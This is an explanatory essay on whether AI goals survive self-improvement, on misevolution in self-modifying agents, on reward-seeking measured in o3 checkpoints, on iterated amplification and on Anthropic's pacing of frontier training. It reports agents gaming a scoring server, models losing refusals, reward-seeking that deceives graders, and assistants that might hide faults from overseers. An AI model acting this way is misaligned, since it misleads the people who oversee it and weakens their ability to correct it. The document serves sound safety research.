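The last possibility is to give AI systems broadly human social and moral drives and accept whatever they come to value. People already do something similar with their grandchildren, whose choices they can't predict. The original goals then don't have to survive, as long as people are content with the process that replaces them.

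### Would a system protect its own goals?

A system that can modify itself might seem likely to preserve its goals without outside help. Suppose its goal is to make durable batteries, and it evaluates an edit that would change the goal to making cheap ones. After the edit it would make fewer durable batteries, so the edit rates poorly by its current goal. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, since it judges a new measure of success by the old one.

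Human behavior offers some support for this. Soares notes that clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs but don't want to rewire themselves to enjoy food only when it helps them reproduce. His example also shows why goal protection is little comfort to a designer, since a system that protects unintended goals has a reason to resist correction.

The claim assumes that the system has clear goals to protect. Someone who takes Ozempic has both an appetite and a wish to be healthier, and uses the drug to curb the appetite. An AI trained to be helpful, to be honest and to score well on tests could be in a similar position. If it edits itself, it may strengthen one of these tendencies at the expense of the others, and aiming to protect its goals doesn't settle which one to strengthen. Its goals may also rest on concepts that it later abandons, as with Ev and DNA.

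The claim also assumes that the system can foresee the effects of a change. It may be able to examine a proposed edit to its code, but ordinary learning changes billions of weights a little at a time, and no one, including the system, can tell from those changes how its goals will be affected. Even if the system has clear goals and full access to its successor's code, the Löbian obstacle may prevent it from proving that the successor's reasoning is sound.

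A system could test its successors. Suppose it asks each new version 1,000 questions about what it would do in various situations, and accepts the version if no more than 10 answers differ from its predecessor's. After 30 accepted versions, up to 300 answers could differ from the original ones. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this drift, but only in the situations the questions cover.

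Traits might also persist without any effort to protect them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies may train new models on the successful reasoning of older ones, which could pass on behaviours or goals along with the solutions. This could happen even if companies select the reasoning for success at the task rather than for the values it expresses. In experiments on subliminal learning, student models picked up preferences from lists of numbers unrelated to those preferences.

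### Evidence from agents that direct their own learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested how self-improvement affects the safety of agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to handle a task). They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways.

The table gives the agents' safety scores before and after they improved themselves. Higher scores are safer. The last column shows scores after the researchers tried a simple fix. For weights, this was a short extra round of safety training, and for memory and workflow it was an added instruction.

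| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | With a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7 billion) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 14 billion) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% | not reported |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7-billion coding model) | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | not reported |
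| Weights (Absolute Zero, 14-billion coding model) | Refusals to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% | not reported |
| Memory (coding model, 480 billion) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (general model, 72 billion) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Absolute Zero's models practised only on programming puzzles that they set themselves, none of which contained anything explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues repeated the training, measured the models' safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. This fits the third premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the training used Python to correct the models' programming mistakes but didn't reward them for refusing harmful requests.

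But the models may refuse less because they have become readier to answer any request for code, not because they have gained a bad goal. The decline may also come from fine-tuning in general rather than from self-direction. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. To separate the effect of self-direction from that of fine-tuning, researchers would have to train the same models for as long on harmless puzzles written by people.

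Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer through tasks that became harder as it improved. Before this training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied. It completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of risky test cases after training, up from 39.5% before.

The memory result is more striking because the model's weights never changed. The agent worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused nearly all requests for malicious code without these notes, but barely half with them in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules only partly reversed the drop in refusals. Developers could still delete the notes, which is much easier than undoing a change to the weights.

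In one simulation, a single event changed how a customer-service agent behaved. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It stored the lesson that refunds lead to good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so that past success pointed towards a harmful shortcut. Several leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases with these memories and never without them. In one case, an agent that had learned to reassure patients advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

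The workflow result can be explained without any change in the agent's goal. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming, the agent generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one. This is sensible for ordinary programs, but when the request was for malware, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

In tests of agents that made their own tools, an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models ended with an insecure tool or an insecure use of one. For example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. This is a failure of competence more than of aims, and the tests didn't measure how safe the agents were before they could make tools.

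The worrying reasoning in Absolute Zero also came from self-directed learning. While training on its own puzzles, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked others to investigate. The sentence may echo science fiction, which is common in the human text used to train models, and it doesn't show that the model had such an aim or would act on it.

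### Evidence from ordinary training

The clearest measurements of what a model pursues come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where people choose the tasks and the graders. They concern reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader would reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A simple game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of a grader. A coding model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers cheating on a test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and solves the problem honestly.

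A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preferences the model follows. The researchers didn't use the simpler method of stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might have recognised the test.

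They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

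The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The last column is also worrying, because a safety test with a grader known to reward honesty would have made the late version look more honest than the early one.

Højmark and colleagues also tested minor coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, across 14 sets of tasks. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, later versions on average followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the preference changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more easily influenced. The size of the trend varied between tasks.

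The effect may depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, may help to explain such differences. They introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training pipelines.

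One such pressure may be variety. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training. If they all concern one task, a trick that works only on that task can be practised up to 10,000 times. If they are split equally across 100 tasks, each such trick can be practised at most 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can still be practised in all 10,000 attempts. In a simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. Variety also favours useful general skills such as arithmetic, so it doesn't have to make a model worse overall.

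Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which set their own problems, both learned more when those problems were more varied. If the hypothesis holds for self-directed learning, the variety that helps such systems learn could also make reward-seeking more likely.

Developers might try to instil good aims before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The two kinds of document led to different behaviour in situations close to those they described, but the difference shrank in less similar ones. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the model scored about the same whichever kind it was trained on. This suggests that a little early training may not make good aims spread widely, though the bad aims didn't spread widely either.

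## Building up the overseer step by step with the learner

Ev tested her design and then left for 100,000 years. Human developers can stay and keep correcting a system as it learns, but this helps only if they can still tell good behaviour from bad as the system gets more capable. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed that AI could help them judge. In his plan, each trusted AI system helps people supervise a slightly stronger one, which bootstraps the overseer along with the learner.

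### An overseer who can ask for help

Christiano starts with an approval-directed agent, Arthur, which takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Hugh's approval of an action is the rating he would give it if Arthur stopped to ask him first. Arthur therefore needs to predict Hugh's ratings well, which is easier than developing a full theory of human values. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues that even a crude model of people would be enough to predict that they would strongly disapprove of an AI that tried to kill or manipulate them.

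The plan is only as good as Hugh's judgement, and Arthur may come to understand its own actions much better than he does. Christiano's first remedy is time. Someone who thinks for an hour about a choice that an agent made in a second can often judge it well, even if the agent is slightly cleverer. His second remedy is to let Hugh consult Arthur:

1. Arthur proposes an action, such as baking a pellet at a higher temperature.
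2. On a random sample of occasions, Hugh rates the proposal himself. The rest of the time, a model trained on his earlier ratings predicts what he would say.
3. When Hugh does the rating, he can question another copy of Arthur, perhaps about what the heat would do to the ingredients.
4. Each answer is also an action by Arthur, so Hugh's approval governs it too, and he may have to rate it with help from a further copy.
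5. Arthur learns from the ratings and becomes a more useful adviser, so Hugh's later ratings are better informed.

The fourth step need not go on forever. If Hugh asks ten questions for each rating and personally rates one action in 100, each rating leads to 0.1 more on average, and the whole chain averages about 1.1 ratings. At first Arthur knows too little to help, so Hugh judges almost alone. Christiano expects the pair to improve together until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits Arthur's ability.

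### One question in parts

The later form of the plan, iterated amplification and distillation, alternates two stages. In amplification, a person works with many copies of the current assistant, each on part of a problem. In distillation, training produces a new assistant that can do alone, and quickly, what the group did slowly. Christiano's ALBA proposal was an earlier version of the same idea. If *H* is the person and *A<sub>n</sub>* is the assistant after *n* rounds, then

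*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = Distill(*H* working with many copies of *A<sub>n</sub>*)

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to keep a battery with a sulphur-based electrolyte in a small bedroom. The first assistant can't answer this reliably, but it is good at short factual questions and sums. The person splits the question into parts and gives each part to a different copy, along with any earlier answers that copy needs.

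| Part of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which poisonous gas could form if damp air got in? | Hydrogen sulphide |
| How much sulphur does the electrolyte contain? | 40 grams |
| How much gas would that make if all of it reacted? | About 30 litres |
| What share of the air in a 30-cubic-metre room is that? | About 0.1% |
| Is that dangerous? | Yes, it can kill within minutes |

The person can look up each answer or ask a second copy of the assistant to check it. Together, the answers imply that the battery is unsafe in the bedroom unless something stops most of the electrolyte from reacting, which leads to further questions about the casing. After an hour, the group has an answer. Thousands of such answers then help train a second assistant, which answers similar questions in seconds. In the next round, the safety of one battery can be one part of a larger question, such as which of twenty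 electrolytes a company should develop.

AlphaZero improves in a similar way, with its search acting as the group and its network as the new assistant. The FAQ makes this comparison with the related AlphaGo Zero, but warns that it covers only the growth in ability and omits the steps meant to keep the assistant aligned. Imitating the group's answers would lose many details, so it mainly serves to get the new assistant started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from rewarding work that the group approves of and thoroughly auditing a random sample of the assistant's explanations. Developers would also invent situations that tempt the assistant to misbehave.

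The overseer has to stay ahead of the learner at every step, so each new assistant should be stronger than the last but much weaker than the group that trains it. The FAQ describes this as two steps forward and one step back. On an invented scale, an assistant at 10 might be part of a group at 30, which trains a new assistant at 20. That assistant might then raise the group to 60. If a laboratory found a faster training method and went straight from an assistant at 10 to one at 40, the group at 30 could not supervise it.

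### The argument by induction

The case for the plan resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that something holds for the first case and that each case carries it to the next. It has three premises:

1. People can make the first assistant trustworthy.
2. If an assistant is trustworthy, people working with copies of it can train a stronger one that is also trustworthy.
3. Small failures at each step don't build up.

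If all three are true, the assistants can become very capable and remain trustworthy. "Trustworthy" here means that an assistant tries to help the people it works for and doesn't try to deceive them, though it may still make mistakes.

The first premise is the most plausible. The FAQ suggests starting with a question-answering system that has so little time to think that it can't do anything dangerous without people recognising the danger. The first two premises would be enough in a mathematical proof, but in training the second can hold only with some probability at each step, so the argument also needs the third.

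Suppose that each step independently preserves trustworthiness with probability 0.99. The probability that it survives fifty steps is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61.

| Chance that a step preserves trustworthiness | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Taking fewer, larger steps helps only if the larger steps are nearly as safe as the smaller ones. Ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of going safely, are about as risky as fifty with a 0.99 chance each. These numbers are invented, and the steps may not be independent. For example, if one undetectable kind of deception causes most failures, it may appear early or not at all. The chance of getting through all fifty steps is then better than 0.61. But later steps may be riskier than earlier ones because they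 involve more capable systems.

Error correction would change the result much more. The calculation assumes that trustworthiness never returns once an assistant has lost it. Suppose instead that people find and repair an untrustworthy assistant with probability *c* in each round. If *g<sub>n</sub>* is the probability that assistant *n* is trustworthy, then

*g*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.99 *g<sub>n</sub>* + *c*(1 − *g<sub>n</sub>*)

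If each step has a 1% chance of turning a good assistant bad, and people repair a fraction *c* of the bad assistants in each round, the share of good assistants settles at *c*/(*c* + 0.01). That is 98% if people repair half of the bad assistants, and 91% if they repair only a tenth. Without repair, making each step ten times safer only postpones the problem. With a 99.9% chance of success at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 37%.

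*c* may be lowest when people most need it to be high, because the untrustworthy assistant is now helping to look for faults. If it hides its own faults and those of its successor, the repair rate could fall close to zero. Some checks should therefore not depend on the current assistant. People could keep an earlier version for comparison, use a model from another developer, or examine a sample of the work themselves. They would also have to repair the assistant before it did something irreversible.

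Christiano hopes the assistants will help correct themselves. The FAQ acknowledges that in a chain of well-meaning assistants, each delegating to the next, the hundredth could end up with a very distorted idea of what people wanted. The plan therefore tries to preserve corrigibility, which here means being very cautious about whether one is really helping. A corrigible assistant asks when it is unsure what people would approve of. Christiano thinks this trait may be simple to learn and may strengthen itself, because a cautious assistant would try to find its own faults. If he is right, an assistant that had become slightly less corrigible would make *c* larger. He accepts that he could be wrong, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

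The plan also includes ways to correct ordinary mistakes, such as combining the answers of several fallible copies, which the FAQ calls reliability amplification. Like the five votes, this helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. A separate process, security amplification, reduces the number of inputs that would make the group behave unpredictably, such as a strangely compelling argument.

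### Where a step could fail

Some critics doubt that "trustworthy" has a fixed meaning that an assistant can pass on to a more capable one. A reward might match human happiness in every situation people can imagine today, but a stronger assistant could create situations where it no longer does. This is the distribution shift that troubled Ev. Corrigibility partly answers this, because an assistant that asks people about new situations doesn't need the right values for them in advance. But the people it asks might not have a settled view either.

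The battery question splits easily into parts because chemists already know which facts matter. However, a scientist who has handled thousands of pellets may sense that a recipe won't last but be unable to give reasons that someone else could check one at a time. A learner trained on experimental results could acquire this kind of judgement, as the laboratory system acquired *q*, while the group overseeing it could not. The learner would then get ahead of its overseers on the tasks that don't split this way.

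One reply is that every computation consists of small steps, so a big enough group could work through the learner's own calculations. But the group would have reason to trust the result only if its members could eventually reach, by steps they understand, any conclusion the learner reaches. This is a stronger sense of being above the universality threshold. Overseers could also test the pellets instead of reproducing the judgement, though testing works poorly for failures that are slow to appear.

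Flaws can also go unnoticed in long arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an overseer who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of looking at the false one. A large group can check them all, but if its members wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, they will reject about ten sound steps along with the false one. Rechecking those eleven or so steps is manageable. A flaw is harder to find when each step looks fine and the fault lies in how the steps fit together. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants YouTube to earn more revenue, so one group of agents sets the subgoal of increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know the subgoal's purpose, meets it by counting every view three times.

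The reply is that the group training an assistant is much stronger than the assistant and can examine a few plans in great detail. This helps against an assistant that deliberately hides a flaw, because the assistant can't tell which plans the group will examine, but it helps less against flaws that arise in the group itself. The FAQ calls it an open question how to make agents more capable in this way without introducing misaligned behaviour.

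Steven Byrnes objects to relying on AI to solve these problems. An AI that could do alignment research without supervision would have to develop new ideas, judge them and build on them. That is the kind of AI that most needs aligning, so people would need the solution before they could safely use the AI to find it.

One answer is that people could choose the problems and judge the results, and give the AI the parts where success is easy to measure. How much this helps depends on how much of alignment research has an easy measure of success, and whether the rest is the difficult part.

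### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The experiment in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers was an attempt to hand over one well-defined part, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explained in April. In weak-to-strong supervision, the problem they worked on, a weak model stands in for people and a strong model stands in for a future AI that is cleverer than they are. The weak model labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels. The measure of success is

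share of gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the weak model's own score, *C* is the strong model's score after training on true answers, and *S* is its score when it has only the weak model's help. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap, as the researchers did, would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97%, as the agents did, would mean 79.4%.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a weak model with half a billion weights and a strong one with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was preferable. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared findings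 on a forum.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, and the agents started with the code for the human-tuned methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues point out, let them use the final test partly as practice. Even so, going from 23% to 97% is a large improvement, and the agents found several quite different methods that recovered more than 60%.

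One of these methods estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong by comparing the weak model's confidence with the strong model's leaning before any training. It corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and then uses the improved model to correct them again. It recovered 78% of the gap. Like sharpening, the method depends on the strong model already having partial knowledge of the answers. The result supports the induction argument, because it means a learner needn't inherit all its overseer's mistakes.

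The agents' methods carried over unevenly. The most effective one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. When Anthropic's researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, the score rose by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one idea there, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so other methods might still work at that scale.

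The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak model.
- In coding, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether their score rose, which revealed the true answer. They used this trick on the five examples they were least sure about.
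- One agent trained many models from different random starting points, kept the luckiest, and built the next generation from it.

People detected and disqualified these entries, but when they patched the set-up, the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours.

The experiment only partly tests the second premise. The agents made progress because a server that held the correct answers kept scoring them, and people supervising a system smarter than themselves would have no such server. The score also measures only how well the strong model does a task, so a model that did it perfectly while planning to deceive its users would get full marks.

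The experiment is a useful but limited reply to Byrnes, because people chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic says it picked this problem because it had one objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. They understood the agents' methods this time, and checking them took far less effort than inventing them would have. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that people can't easily verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

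In August, Anthropic described a follow-up in which Claude trained other models to avoid common alignment failures such as deception and flattery. Claude's best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so this result carried over to a larger scale better than the April one did. The follow-up still relied on public benchmarks to measure success, and people had written those benchmarks for faults they already knew about.

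### Checkpoints between generations

In Christiano's plan, people examine each assistant before it helps build the next one. In practice, this requires companies to notice when AI is taking over their research, and then make time for the examination.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this. According to Cotra, the company meets it when its models are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

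People disagree about whether Anthropic has already reached the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not, though with less confidence than before. In its stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the 15 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which Cotra takes to show that the company has crossed the threshold.

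METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date in question. A threshold based on the pace of progress is bound to be slow, because it takes several months of data to see that a trend has changed and more work to find out why. If each generation of models takes only a few months, the next one may be helping with research before anyone has determined whether the last one crossed the threshold. The threshold also measures speed rather than whether a model is trustworthy, so people can use it only to decide when to investigate more closely.

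Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

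As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

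The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians from a wide range of outcomes:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
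| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the same modelling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, which means the training run starts later but with better methods.

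Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, the waits would total 84 days. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was a real sacrifice or just a normal gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

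Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make a step safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without halting development. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China.

The forecasts measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not what the safety work achieves in the meantime. Six weeks spent on security and alignment could be worth much more than two or three days if that work raises the chance of catching a bad model. A 14-day wait allows two rounds of week-long tests, but these could easily miss a fault that appears only with long use, like that of the simulated customer-service agent.
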